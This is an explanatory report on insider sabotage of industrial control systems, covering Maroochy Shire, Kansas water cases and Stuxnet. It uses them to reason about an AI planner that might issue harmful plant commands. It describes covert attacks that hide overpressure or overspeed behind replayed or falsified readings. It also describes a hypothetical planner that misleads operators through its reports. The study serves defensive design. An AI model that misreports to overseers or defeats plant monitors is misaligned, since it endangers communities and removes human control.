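# Sabotage of industrial control systems from a trusted position, and what it shows about an AI planner that may turn against its plant

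## How plants are controlled, and what a trusted position gives

Industrial control systems are the computers, instruments and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment, power distribution, oil refining and factory production. A false command to one of them can spill sewage, cut off electricity or wreck machinery. In several of the best-documented cases of sabotage, the command came from a position the plant already relied on. In 2000, a former contractor used his knowledge of the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, to sabotage it. The malware Stuxnet, which attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, worked from inside the plant's controllers.

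Past cases of sabotage by insiders have a new use now that plant owners are connecting AI systems to physical equipment. An AI system that directs a plant is given access to do its job, so if it issued harmful commands, it would be more like a disloyal employee than a burglar. These cases are some of the little evidence available on what reveals such harm and what stops it.

### Running a physical process

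A water tank can introduce the parts of a control system. The tank has a floor area of 1 square metre and is 3 metres high, so each metre of depth holds 1 cubic metre of water. Water drains out to the users, a pump refills the tank, and the operators want the level to stay at 1.5 metres.

A sensor turns a physical property, here the depth of the water, into a signal. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker, a motor or the tank's pump, turns a signal into physical action. The controller (a programmable logic controller, or PLC) is an industrial computer that reads the sensors and drives the actuators many times a second. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents against real controllers, describes this work as a repeating scan. The controller reads the sensor values, runs its program using stored data and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the actuators.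 The process responds, and the next scan starts from that response. Engineers call this a closed loop.

A setpoint is the value that a controller tries to hold. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, explains that control loops can be nested, so one loop may take its setpoint from the result of another, and that cycle times run from milliseconds to minutes. In the tank, a slow loop compares the level with 1.5 metres and picks a pump rate. A fast loop inside the controller takes that rate as its setpoint and drives the motor to match it. The fast loop doesn't check whether the rate makes sense for the tank, so the controller will accurately hold even a rate that will flood the floor.

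Staff follow all this on the operator display, the control-room screen that shows readings and alarms and takes commands. Where a process covers a wide area, such as a water network or power grid, software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers readings from the controllers and passes commands down to them. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre requests data from the field equipment at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. Software therefore builds the display from slightly old readings that have passed through a sensor, a controller and a network. At a remote pumping station, there may be nobody on site to check the water itself. Anything that can change a reading along that path can change what the staff believe about the tank.

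The engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write and load a controller's program, gives deeper access than an operator has. An operator can request a different pump rate, but someone with the workstation can change how the controller responds to that request and which readings it sends to the display.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical analysis of Stuxnet, divides industrial control into production systems, which make the product, and protection systems, which detect abnormal conditions and keep them from destroying equipment or endangering people. A safety controller is a separate controller on the protection side whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is passed. It normally has its own sensors and its own means of acting, such as a shut-off valve. NIST notes that engineers used to keep these systems physically separate from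 the rest of the control system, with no network connection, but that some modern designs let the two communicate or put both functions in one device. A safety controller is still a computer that runs a program, and the Triton malware reached one in 2017.

The tank has a cruder protection, a float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply. It cuts the power when the water reaches 2.7 metres, 30 centimetres below the rim. The switch has no program or network address, and it takes no reading from the controller. It is an independent barrier, meaning a protection that works without any software, data or network that an attacker can change. It prevents only overflow, and does nothing if the pump stops and the tank runs dry, or if rapid changes of speed wear out the motor. Somebody also has to test it now and then, since a stuck float looks the same as one that has never had to move.

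### Outsiders and trusted positions

Langner divides an attack on a control system into three layers: the IT layer, through which the malware spreads, the control layer, where it manipulates the process, and the physical layer, where the damage happens. An outsider who wants to flood the floor has to get through the IT layer to reach the control layer, and then has to work out what to change. Zhou and colleagues built this second problem into their test by giving AI agents a network connection to a controller and a description of the process, but not the controller's program or the map that links its variables to the equipment. The same pump command may be a named variable on one make of controller and a numbered location on another. A change that the controller accepts may also have no effect, because the variable plays no part in the process or because the program overwrites the new value.

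Someone in a trusted position skips most of this. A trusted position is the access, credentials or system knowledge that a plant grants to someone or something it relies on. Official definitions of an insider are similar, but they differ on whether an insider must be a person. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts any person who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff, as well as former staff who remember how the systems work. NIST's glossary defines an insider as an "entity" inside the security perimeter that has authority to use a system and uses it in ways the people who granted that authority did not approve. An entity need not be a person, so a piece of software could fit.

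Malware can also gain a trusted position by breaking in. Once it runs inside a controller, as Stuxnet did, the rest of the plant treats its output as the controller's own. Defenders then face much the same problem as they would with a dishonest engineer.

A trusted position gives its holder, among other things, knowledge of the process, including which pump feeds which tank, what its limits are, and what a normal day looks like.

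A trusted position also gives the right to command. The controller accepts an instruction because it comes through the proper channel, in the proper form, from an authorized account. NIST's examples of accidental threats include an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint. A saboteur who types 100 on purpose sends the same message. Checks on passwords and network traffic cannot distinguish the two, and neither can the controller, which will accept both unless somebody has programmed it to refuse values above some limit.

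The last is influence over what others see. This may be technical, such as altering the readings on their way to the display, or it may come from ordinary credibility. If the person who looks after the tank writes in the shift log that a faulty sensor is setting off the high-level alarm, the next shift will probably believe it.

Control engineers who study security use a similar scheme. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies attackers on three dimensions: how much they know about the system, what data they can read, and what data they can alter. The fit is rough, because the paper treats altering a command and altering a reading as the same kind of resource, while to a control room they are very different events. The paper also calculates the greatest harm an attacker could do by adding a false offset to the signals while staying hidden, and finds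 that the attack does not require a perfect model of the plant. Gaps in an insider's knowledge are therefore little comfort.

A designer should worry most about an attacker who has all three. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of this research, mostly assumes an attacker who can alter either the sensor signals or the actuator signals, a restriction it acknowledges simplifies the analysis. An attacker with full knowledge of the system and access to both can mount a covert attack, which is provably undetectable under the review's assumptions. In the tank, this would mean running the pump too fast and subtracting the extra water from every level reading, so that all the numbers agree with one another. The review treats full knowledge as a worst case, and real attackers often have less. The proof also covers only detectors that rely on signals the attacker controls,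 so a separate float switch or a wet floor could still reveal the attack.

### The AI planner

A planner is an AI system that decides what a plant or robot should do next and sends commands to the controllers beneath it. It is a kind of AI agent, which CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries, describes as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own. In the guidance's terms, a planner is active AI, which influences control directly, rather than passive AI, which makes recommendations that staff may or may not follow.

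An AI planner's inputs and outputs depend on the site, but it usually reads current sensor values, stored past readings, alarms, production orders and messages from staff, and writes setpoints, start and stop commands, and the order in which jobs run. In a robot cell, where one controller works on a part and another moves the robot that loads and unloads it, the planner takes the place of the supervisor above both. It might read camera images and the state of the gripper, and write the next task, the target position and a speed limit. If the planner is built on a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots), it typically works in turns, much like the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested. The model picks one action, a surrounding program checks it and carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action.

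The planner also writes text for people, such as a summary for the shift log, an explanation of an alarm, or a reason for changing the pump rate. Older control software also wrote logs and alarm messages but seldom gave reasons.

The planner takes over the tank's slow loop. It reads the level, sets the pump rate and reports to the operators. The controller runs the pump at whatever rate it receives, and the float switch is unchanged.

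Such a system doesn't need to break in to hold a trusted position, because the owner gives it one during installation. The engineers describe the process to it, or connect it through an interface that already names the pumps and tanks, so it starts with the map that Zhou and colleagues hid from their agents. The administrators give it an account with authority to change setpoints. The operators read its reports to save time. CISA recommends that logs record the AI under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines. This would help investigators separate its commands from everyone else's afterwards, but the controller would still carry out the AI's commands.

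In CISA's survey of established and potential uses, the AI models near the equipment are mostly predictive ones, used for tasks such as spotting faults early, while language models usually sit in the business network and may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and to make sure that the plant can fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They also state that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. A plant that followed this voluntary advice would limit the planner's authority to issue commands, which is valuable, but the planner would keep most of its knowledge and influence. A person who approves each change of pump rate based on the planner's own summary is a weaker check than "human in the loop" suggests. CISA gives a related warning that operators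 who rely on AI may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and it suggests training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.

CISA's table of AI risks has ten entries, including model drift, fabricated answers and manipulation by outsiders. CISA describes the list as incomplete, and it does not include a model that itself selects harmful actions. To cover that risk, designers can assume an adversarial planner, meaning one that is able to choose harmful commands and misleading reports. They assume this for the purposes of the design, without claiming that any existing system behaves this way. The cause could be a fault in training, a malicious instruction hidden in the data the planner reads, or an intruder who has taken it over. Some protections work whether the planner is hostile or merely wrong, as the float switch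 does when it stops an overflow. This partly answers the objection that the assumption is too pessimistic and that owners would do better to spend the money on making planners reliable. Other protections help with only one of these problems. A planner's explanation of its own decisions can help staff find honest mistakes, but it is of very little use if the planner is trying to mislead them.

### Four questions for each case

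The documented cases differ in almost every way, from the type of plant to the attacker's motive, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one. The tank example shows how to answer them.

1. *What position did the attacker hold?* For the tank, it is the planner's: a valid account, knowledge of the process and a place in the reporting line. In a real case the answer has to say how the attacker came by the position, and whether anyone could have withdrawn it.
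2. *What commands did the attacker send?* Suppose that the planner asks for the highest pump rate and keeps asking. The request is well formed and within the pump's rating, and on a day of heavy demand it would be correct. Only its effect on the level makes it harmful.
3. *What did the operators see?* This turns on the wiring. If the display takes the level straight from the controller, the operators can watch it climb past 1.5 metres, and the planner can only try to explain it away. If the display takes its figures from the planner, they may see a steady 1.5.
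4. *What exposed the attack or limited the harm?* The two can come apart. The float switch cuts the pump's power at 2.7 metres and keeps the floor dry, but it alerts nobody unless someone has connected it to an alarm. If it resets itself as the water falls, the pump starts again, and the tank could hover just under 2.7 metres for days while the display reads 1.5.

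## Maroochy Shire, 2000: a former contractor and a sewage system

In early 2000, the pumps that moved sewage through Maroochy Shire, a district on the coast of Queensland, Australia, kept failing for no reason anyone could find. A jury later found that Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation of the pumps' control system, had been attacking it by radio. Most of the detail comes from two reconstructions. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) draws on the court proceedings and a presentation by the water authority. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) builds a timeline from public sources and examines who could have noticed something at each step.

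### The network and its site supervisor

The shire had about 120,000 people and 880 kilometres of gravity sewers, in which sewage runs downhill. They carried about 35 million litres a day, and 142 pumping stations lifted the sewage onwards from low points in the pipes. If a station's pumps stop, sewage keeps arriving and the station eventually overflows.

Hunter Watertech, the Australian firm that supplied the SCADA system, had fitted each station with a PDS Compact 500 controller. The controller started and stopped the pumps, took instructions from the control centre and sent back alarms and readings. Two computers monitored all the stations. Messages travelled through repeater stations on a private two-way radio system with three frequencies.

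Each message carried the number of the station that had sent it, and the rest of the system relied on that number to identify the sender. Anyone with a suitable radio, one of the supplier's controllers and the supplier's configuration program could therefore send messages as any station. Abrams and Weiss found no cyber security policies at either the council or the supplier, and no defences in the system. Alarms went out through the same controller and radio network as commands, so an intruder who could stop a pump could often also stop the alarm that should have reported it. Neither reconstruction describes a separate alarm line.

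Boden, a man in his late forties, had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project for about two years. He resigned on 3 December 1999 after falling out with the firm. At about the same time he asked the council for a job, and the council told him to ask again later. He did so in January 2000, and it turned him down. He had never worked for the council and had left its supplier before the attack, but Abrams and Weiss call him the "ultimate insider" because of what he knew. Witnesses at his trial testified that the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's technical staff were likely to. He counts as an insider under CISA's definition but not clearly under NIST's, because he no longer had authority to use the system.

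Accounts of Boden's motive differ. Abrams and Weiss write that he wanted to get even with both the council and his former employer. According to OODA Loop (2004), a security news site, he hoped the council would hire him as a consultant to clean up the pollution he was causing. Boden contested the charges, so both are inferences from his circumstances. His motive matters a little for how the attack would look from the control room, because a man who wants to be paid to fix a system has a strong reason to make his sabotage look like a fault.

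### Blaming the installation

The system was new and already had some faults. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it normally had no more than three or four a day until late January 2000, when the number rose sharply. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, or ran without a break. Some stations locked up. Some stations sent false alarms, while at others pumps shut down without any alarm reaching the central computer. At times the control centre lost contact with stations.

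The council sensibly suspected the installation first. Bugs are common in new systems, and from the control room, a pump stopped by a false command looks the same as one stopped by a software bug. Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage systems at the time, later observed that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked the system thoroughly, and operators inspected pipes and valves at the stations. They found nothing wrong, and the faults continued.

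The reinstallation had still been a useful test, because it should have removed any mistake in the original installation. But Stringfellow noted that the settings at the stations kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically. The engineers could not tell where the changes came from, because the system kept no log and showed little beyond simple messages such as "pump running" or "tank full". In early February Hunter Watertech installed a program to record traffic on the radio network, but it took until mid-March to confirm that a person was responsible. By Idaho National Laboratory's count, troubleshooting had taken nearly two months. Stuxnet's makers later exploited the same ambiguity deliberately, by making their damage look like equipment failure.

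### Station 14

Yager, a Hunter Watertech employee whom the firm had appointed to investigate the faults, settled the question. He recorded the signals and messages on the radio network, and the recordings indicated that the messages corrupting the system came from pumping station 14. When he checked the station, it was working properly and showed no sign of tampering.

Yager concluded that a second PDS Compact 500 elsewhere was using the number 14. He changed the real station's number to 3, so any later message carrying the number 14 had to be false.

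Renumbering the station took little effort and could distinguish the two explanations. If the station's own controller was faulty, its bad messages would continue under the new number, but an impersonator who didn't know about the change would keep using the old one. When the system malfunctioned again on 16 March, Yager exchanged messages over the network with a sender using the number 14, which no longer belonged to any station.

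Yager altered his program to exclude messages from station 14, and for a short time this worked. Then the intruder shut Yager's computer out of the network for a while and carried on as station 1. The switch was good evidence of a person, because a faulty device does not pick a new number when somebody blocks the old one. It also showed that blocking numbers was a weak defence. Yager could safely block 14 because he had first moved the real station to another number. Blocking 1 would presumably have cut off the real station 1 as well, unless he renumbered it, and the intruder could respond to each change by choosing another number.

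### The spill

Recognising the sabotage did not stop it, and the faults became more frequent and more severe. The central computer could no longer control the stations properly, and the council sent technicians out to run the pumps by hand. Ukrainian grid operators also fell back on manual operation in 2015, but at Maroochy it wasn't enough. On 26 March, ten days after Yager's encounter with the false station, the Boomba Street pumping station in the suburb of Pacific Paradise overflowed.

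About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped, a little over 2 per cent of what the network carried in a day. It polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area, flowed into a tidal canal, and reached parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. A representative of the environmental authority said that marine life died and the creek turned black. Suppressing alarms could not hide the spill from residents, whose complaints Idaho National Laboratory lists among the signs available to staff.

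The reconstructions support months of interference but only one recorded overflow. Some retellings suggest a long series of spills, and OODA Loop says Boden pumped hundreds of thousands of litres into public waterways over two months. There may have been only one recorded overflow because technicians could correct most of the faults on site before a station filled up, although this is a guess. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than 500,000.

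Idaho National Laboratory also found that the number of faults did not return to normal until October, six months after the last intrusion, because the interference had compounded the system's problems. Abrams and Weiss report trial evidence that the problems associated with the attack stopped when police arrested Boden. Both can be true if the false messages stopped at once but the altered settings, and any faults in the new system unrelated to the attack, took months to fix.

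### The arrest and the evidence in the car

On the evening of 23 April, between about 7:30 and 9:00, an intruder using the number of station 4 disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. Around 10:00 police stopped Boden's car.

Accounts conflict on why police stopped the former contractor, even within one paper. In their overview, Abrams and Weiss write that a policeman happened to pull him over for a traffic violation. In their detailed review of the evidence, they write that he was already under suspicion and surveillance. In Idaho National Laboratory's version, which fits the second account, the council told police that he was near the repeater stations, and police put out a bulletin for him. The second account is more likely, and it gives the defenders more credit. Even so, the radio log could show that somebody was impersonating stations but not who it was, and in mid-March the engineers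 still could not identify him.

The car contained almost everything needed to impersonate a station:

- a PDS Compact 500 with its number set to 4, whose serial number showed that it should have been in Hunter Watertech's possession
- a laptop with the supplier's configuration program, which somebody had installed or reinstalled on 29 February
- a two-way radio tuned to the repeater stations, with serial numbers that matched a delivery to Hunter Watertech
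- the leads to connect the three.

A police computer expert testified that someone had last run the program at 9:31 that night. The times when the laptop was switched on and off also matched the attack times in Yager's log. This match was probably the strongest link, because the two records came from different machines and Boden had no control over one of them. Boden told police that everything in the car was his, and he later wrote to ask for his property back. He also told them that he had been up to Rainbow Beach and that he used the computer for study, letters and the family business.

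### What the court decided

Boden's defence relied on the ambiguity that had delayed the investigation, arguing that system malfunctions or mistakes by council staff could have produced some of the messages behind the charges. He pointed to three sets of identical messages sent on the same day from three different addresses, only one of which the prosecution attributed to him. If the other two had an innocent cause, perhaps the third did as well.

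An engineer named Lewer, who had worked on the installation for Hunter Watertech, answered that all three sets came from the supplier's configuration program, and that people trying to repair the intruder's damage had sent the other two. Yager agreed, ruling out mechanical error and attributing the other two sets to maintenance staff. The prosecution's answer explains the messages, but it also shows how hard the log was to read. The saboteur and the repair crews used the same program, and some of their messages were identical. The messages differed in who sent them and what effect they had, but the log recorded only a number that anyone could claim.

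The Court of Appeal decided the case on 10 May 2002, according to Queensland Judgments, a database of the state's court decisions. It allowed the appeal in part and set aside the convictions on counts 21 to 26, but refused the contractor leave to appeal against his two-year sentence. In June 2003 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal. The common account of the case ends with a conviction, a two-year sentence and a failed appeal, and Abrams and Weiss's timeline has the court rejecting the appeal in March 2002.

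The Court of Appeal considered, among other issues, whether the evidence could support the jury's verdicts. It set aside six of the thirty convictions, so the general proof that Boden was the intruder was not enough for every count. The verdicts also covered only acts from about 28 February, although the prosecution had charged offences from 9 February and Idaho National Laboratory dates the first intrusions to late January. Somebody had reloaded the laptop's software on 28 February. Boden may plausibly have caused the earlier faults, but the evidence for that is weaker.

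The figures given for the number of attacks count different things. Abrams and Weiss say that he drove around issuing commands on at least 46 occasions. The police expert found that the configuration program had run at least 31 times between 7 and 19 April. The thirty convictions were 27 for computer offences, one for serious environmental harm and two for stealing. OODA Loop reported all thirty as charges of computer hacking. Later works that repeat a figure add little support for it, since many of them rely on the same few documents. For example, MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, cites Abrams and Weiss for every act it describes.

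People can also make the opposite mistake and take a fault for sabotage. In 2011 a pump at an Illinois water plant kept turning on and off until it burned out. The control system's logs showed connections from foreign internet addresses, and news outlets reported a cyberattack. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (Hassanzadeh, Rasekh and colleagues, 2020) reports that investigators found the pump had malfunctioned several times in recent years, and that the contractor with remote access to the system had been on a personal trip to Russia. Logs like these, which the staff at Maroochy lacked, misled people in Illinois until somebody asked the contractor where he had been.

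### Which controls would have stopped him

Abrams and Weiss used the case to test NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal information systems, which groups its controls into seventeen families. They matched Boden's acts to the families as follows.

| What Boden did | Matching control family | What it would have meant at Maroochy |
|---|---|---|
| Stole equipment | Media protection | Only authorised people can hold portable equipment and storage media |
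| Sent commands by radio | Access control; identification and authentication | A device must prove its identity before it can connect, and the radio link is encrypted |
| Used false station numbers | Access control | Permission depends on a verified device, and a claimed number is not enough |
| Sent false data and instructions, and disabled alarms | System and information integrity | Monitoring tools look for unauthorised use while the system is running |

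Abrams and Weiss also found no sign that the contract between the council and Hunter Watertech set out any security duties for the firm or its staff. Nobody had trained employees to recognise an attack, there was no emergency plan, and the response to the spill was improvised. US policy from 2006 called for encryption on portable computers that carry agency data, but they judged that it would have had little or no practical effect in this case, because Boden had loaded the software himself and did not need to read anyone's data.

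The two conclude that a determined and knowledgeable adversary like Boden could potentially defeat the controls, even though each of his acts has a matching one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more confident and think the controls would arguably have prevented all his malicious acts. They add that an organisation should end a former employee's access immediately.

Much of the disagreement depends on when the attack takes place. After December 1999 Boden had no right to use the system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues seem right that his equipment would have been useless if the stations had accepted only verified devices and somebody had revoked access for the ones he could reach. A year earlier, when he was the site supervisor, he would probably have helped set up the verification, and his own device would have passed it. Authentication does little to stop a person or a planner who is authorized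 to use the system.

Closing an account would also not have been enough to withdraw his access, which depended on a radio, a controller, a program and two years' knowledge of the network. Nobody could take back the knowledge, but the equipment was easier to deal with. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the case for signs that staff might have noticed and found sixteen from the weeks before the investigation began. It rated three as easy to perceive: radio traffic from an odd station address, a missing radio and a missing controller. In practice, the radio traffic was hard to see without a log. The laboratory had the benefit of hindsight, and a supplier in the middle of fitting out 142 stations could easily lose track of one controller. Still, Hunter Watertech would have needed no security technology to check its stock when its site supervisor resigned.

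### Access that outlasts the job

Later cases in the water industry follow the same pattern with simpler tools. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe a radio engineer who was fired in late 2013 by a company that made smart water meters. A few weeks later, he began logging in to the base stations that collected readings from the meters. He changed passwords and radio frequencies and overwrote scripts. Five water utilities in three US states had problems with their meter systems, and staff had to collect the data by hand. A default password let him in, so he needed no special skill. The company had not recorded login details before May 2014, so investigators could not tie some earlier anomalies to him, much as the engineers at Maroochy had no log for the first weeks of faults. Investigators traced later logins to his home internet address.

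Post Rock Rural Water District in Ellsworth County, Kansas, employed Wyatt Travnichek from January 2018 until he resigned in January 2019. The district served more than 1,500 retail customers and ten wholesale customers across eight counties. According to the *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2021), it periodically had him log in remotely to monitor its drinking-water plant after hours. On 27 March 2019, about two months after he left, someone used the remote login system to shut down the plant and turn off one of its filters.

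Investigators traced the intrusion to Travnichek's phone and established that he had it with him at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (2021). He said he had been drunk and remembered nothing about that night. Travnichek did not need the preparation that Boden had put in. The district had set up remote control of the plant because nobody was there at night, and Travnichek could still use it after he left the job.

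Travnichek pleaded guilty to tampering with a public water system and to recklessly damaging a protected computer. The tampering charge carried a maximum of twenty years in prison, but both sides recommended twelve months and one day. The tampering charge required proof that he meant to harm a "person", which under the Safe Drinking Water Act includes companies and municipalities. The grand jury accused him of intending to harm the water district but did not claim that he meant to harm its customers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the indictment, an Environmental Protection Agency official said that Travnichek had "threatened the safety and health of an entire community". The shutdown affected the plant's cleaning and disinfecting processes, but prosecutors did not allege that untreated water reached anyone or that anyone fell ill.

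The physical harm in these cases was small given the access the attackers had. Maroochy was by far the worst, and even there, Hassanzadeh and colleagues remark, the damage could have been more extensive, since Boden had supervised the project covering every station. This pattern may not hold generally. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reviewed only public, well-documented incidents, and they warn that many others go undetected or are kept secret to protect utilities' reputations. Attackers' aims also vary, and one who is drunk or has a grudge may never try to do as much damage as he can.

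Promptly revoking access would have prevented the Kansas shutdown and probably the interference with the meters, but it would not have helped the Tehama-Colusa Canal Authority, which supplies irrigation water to farms in California. In August 2007 an electrical supervisor there installed unauthorised software on the SCADA system and damaged the computer that diverted water from the Sacramento River. He was reportedly still an employee, and the computers were his responsibility. The damage cost the authority more than $5,000, and its staff could still operate the canals by hand.

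## Stuxnet at Natanz: valid commands and false readings

The makers of Stuxnet seem to have wanted to cause the kind of confusion that delayed the engineers at Maroochy. Their code changed the programs inside the controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant so that centrifuges would break while the operator displays looked normal. SecurityWeek, like most accounts, attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

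Most of the technical detail comes from three analyses. Symantec, a US security company, published its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* in 2011, after gathering more than 3,000 samples. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an older version that antivirus companies had overlooked. In a paper from the same year, Langner matched the code to the layout of the plant, which he worked out partly from footage on Iranian television.

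All three accounts explain the code better than the events at Natanz. There is no public information on how many controllers the malware reached. Soon after Symantec updated its dossier, Langner (2011) wrote that researchers could say what Stuxnet was meant to do at Natanz, but not what it did.

### The cascade and its controllers

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall cylinder, the rotor, so fast that the molecules with heavier uranium atoms collect near the wall. One centrifuge separates only a little, so a plant pipes many together into a cascade. At Natanz a cascade had 164 IR-1 centrifuges in 15 stages, and the machines in a stage shared the same pipes. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, the widest, which had 24 machines. Enriched gas moved through narrowing stages towards stage 1, and depleted gas moved towards stage 15.

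The IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete European design that Iran had obtained through the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan. It broke so often that another failure would have surprised nobody at Natanz. According to Langner, Iran could build the machines faster than they failed, so it accepted the failures and added control equipment to keep the cascades running despite them.

The Cascade Protection System dealt with the failures. Each machine had a vibration sensor and three fast shut-off valves on its pipes. If a rotor began to shake dangerously, the valves closed and isolated that machine. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), by the Institute for Science and International Security, a US group that studies nuclear programmes, explains that a crashing rotor releases a pulse of hot gas. Without the valves, the pulse would travel down the pipes and wreck more machines.

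Isolating machines raises the pressure in the rest of the stage, because the remaining machines have to take the same gas. The rotors tolerate very little pressure above a near-vacuum, so Iran's engineers gave each stage an exhaust valve. When the pressure reading passed a setpoint, a small controller opened the valve and released the excess gas into a dump system. A large Siemens controller supervised up to six cascades, or 984 machines. The operator display showed each machine as a dot, green if running and grey if isolated. Grey dots were common enough to appear in official press photographs from 2008.

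The Centrifuge Drive System set the speed of the centrifuges. Each had its own motor, which ran on alternating current from a frequency converter. The rotor turned once per cycle of the current, so the frequency fixed the speed. A smaller Siemens controller for each cascade set the converters' frequency. Khan gave the normal speed in his 2004 confession as 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), which is 1,050 hertz.

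### The overpressure attack

The earlier of Stuxnet's two attacks hijacked the protection system. Someone submitted a copy of the version that carried this attack to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but the antivirus industry did not identify it until 2013. McDonald and colleagues traced the internet servers that controlled it back to November 2005.

Stuxnet's code placed itself between the controller's program and the plant's signals. For weeks it passed every reading and command through unchanged, so the protection system worked as usual while the code checked that the cascades had settled into steady running. McDonald and colleagues list the conditions it checked, which covered running times, valve positions and pressures, and estimate that the wait could last about 30 days.

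Then the code took 21 snapshots of the readings, one second apart, and fed them to the controller's program in a loop. Engineers call this substitution of earlier, normal readings for current ones a replay. The program kept calculating normal responses to the old readings, but the code no longer let its commands reach the valves. The display took its readings from the same controller, so the recording also went to the operators and any alarm software. Langner describes this as both a denial of control and a denial of view, because the program had lost control of the process and the readings available to it and the operators did not show this.

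While the recording played, the code closed the shut-off valves on 110 of the 164 machines. It isolated every machine in the two stages at each end of the cascade, which blocked the gas from leaving. It isolated none in the feed stage, where gas kept arriving, so the pressure rose in the machines still connected.

The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code falsified the stored calibration that the pressure controllers use to convert the sensors' electrical signals into pressure readings. Every signal would then have come out as a normal pressure, however high the real one was, so the controllers would have followed their setpoints correctly and never opened the valves.

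McDonald and colleagues read this part of the code differently. They describe a group of up to 25 "auxiliary valves" that control the flow of gas into or out of each stage or the whole cascade. Langner objected that the first fifteen are relief valves, citing a control-room screen on which the arrows beside them lead out of the centrifuges into a separate collecting pipe. The Institute for Science and International Security, which discussed the attack with Symantec, also thought that most of the 25 could be on the dump line. Langner's reading seems better supported because it matches the plant's own diagram.

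To end an attack run, the code waited until the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its expected value, or until time limits of up to about two hours ran out. It then opened nearly all the auxiliary valves, which would have emptied the cascade if they were on the dump line. For the last seven minutes it kept replaying false values and blocked any attempt to change the valves, so an operator who tried to intervene from the control room would have achieved nothing.

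The replay was detectable because it repeated a 21-second recording about 350 times in two hours, and readings from real sensors never repeat exactly. A person watching millibar figures on a screen would probably not notice the repetition, but software could. Later sections explain the mathematics of detecting it.

The gas pressure at the rotor wall was normally about 20 to 30 torr (normal air pressure is 760), and the gas turns solid at about 130 torr at room temperature. Five times the normal pressure is therefore enough, or nearly enough, to deposit solid uranium hexafluoride inside a spinning rotor and throw it off balance. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that one run of the attack would destroy up to 30 machines in a cascade, or 18 per cent, if the feed stage survived, and up to 54 if it did not. Some of the isolated machines might also be damaged, because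 the gas trapped inside them would heat up with no way to lose the heat. Langner thinks the attackers wanted less damage than this, and that the code monitored the machines so closely because its makers wanted to strain the rotors and shorten their lives without causing a mass failure that engineers could trace.

Researchers knew of this attack before they had a working copy, and at first they disagreed about whether it worked. The versions that circulated in 2009 and 2010 still carried the code, but Symantec concluded in its dossier that the attack was unfinished or disabled. Langner found that implausible in 2011, partly because in his laboratory the malware still searched controllers for traces of the attack. The 2007 version showed that both were partly right. It contained the complete attack, and Langner's 2013 paper accepts that later versions carried the attack without running it.

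### The rotor-speed attack

The makers compiled a new version on 22 June 2009, and it infected its first known target twelve hours later. It attacked the drive system and left the protection system alone.

The new code monitored the drives for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that includes the IR-1's normal 1,050, before it began sending them commands. Multiplying the frequency in hertz by 60 gives the rotor's speed in revolutions per minute.

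| Frequency command | Rotor speed | Against the normal 63,000 rpm | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1410 Hz | 84,600 rpm | 34 per cent faster | First run, lasting 15 minutes |
| 2 Hz | 120 rpm | Almost stopped | Second run, about 27 days later |
| 1064 Hz | 63,840 rpm | 1 per cent faster | Later in the second run, which lasted 50 minutes in all |

The cycle then repeated, with about 27 days between runs. Over nearly two months, the drives received harmful commands for little more than an hour.

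The 1410-hertz command strained the rotors directly. The stress in a spinning cylinder's wall grows with the square of its speed, so a third more speed means about 80 per cent more stress. Langner doubts that 15 minutes of this, including the time spent accelerating, would have broken many rotors at once. The second run worked by resonance. An IR-1 runs above certain critical speeds at which its rotor vibrates, and the rotor can break each time it passes through one of them. Slowing the machines almost to a stop and speeding them up again took them through all of these speeds twice. The 1064-hertz command would have been harmless alone, because it only returned the rotors to about their normal speed.

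The drives received these commands in the expected format, over the plant's internal network, from the controller that was supposed to direct them. Like the operator's 100 in NIST's example of a mistyped setpoint, the commands themselves were valid. Each drive had a maximum frequency, but the controller could change it. Symantec found that the code raised the maximum and then told the drive to run at it. A limit on a controller's commands gives little protection if the controller can change the limit. The code also changed settings that appear to govern the drives' warnings and fault responses, although Symantec cautions that some of its descriptions of these settings may be wrong.

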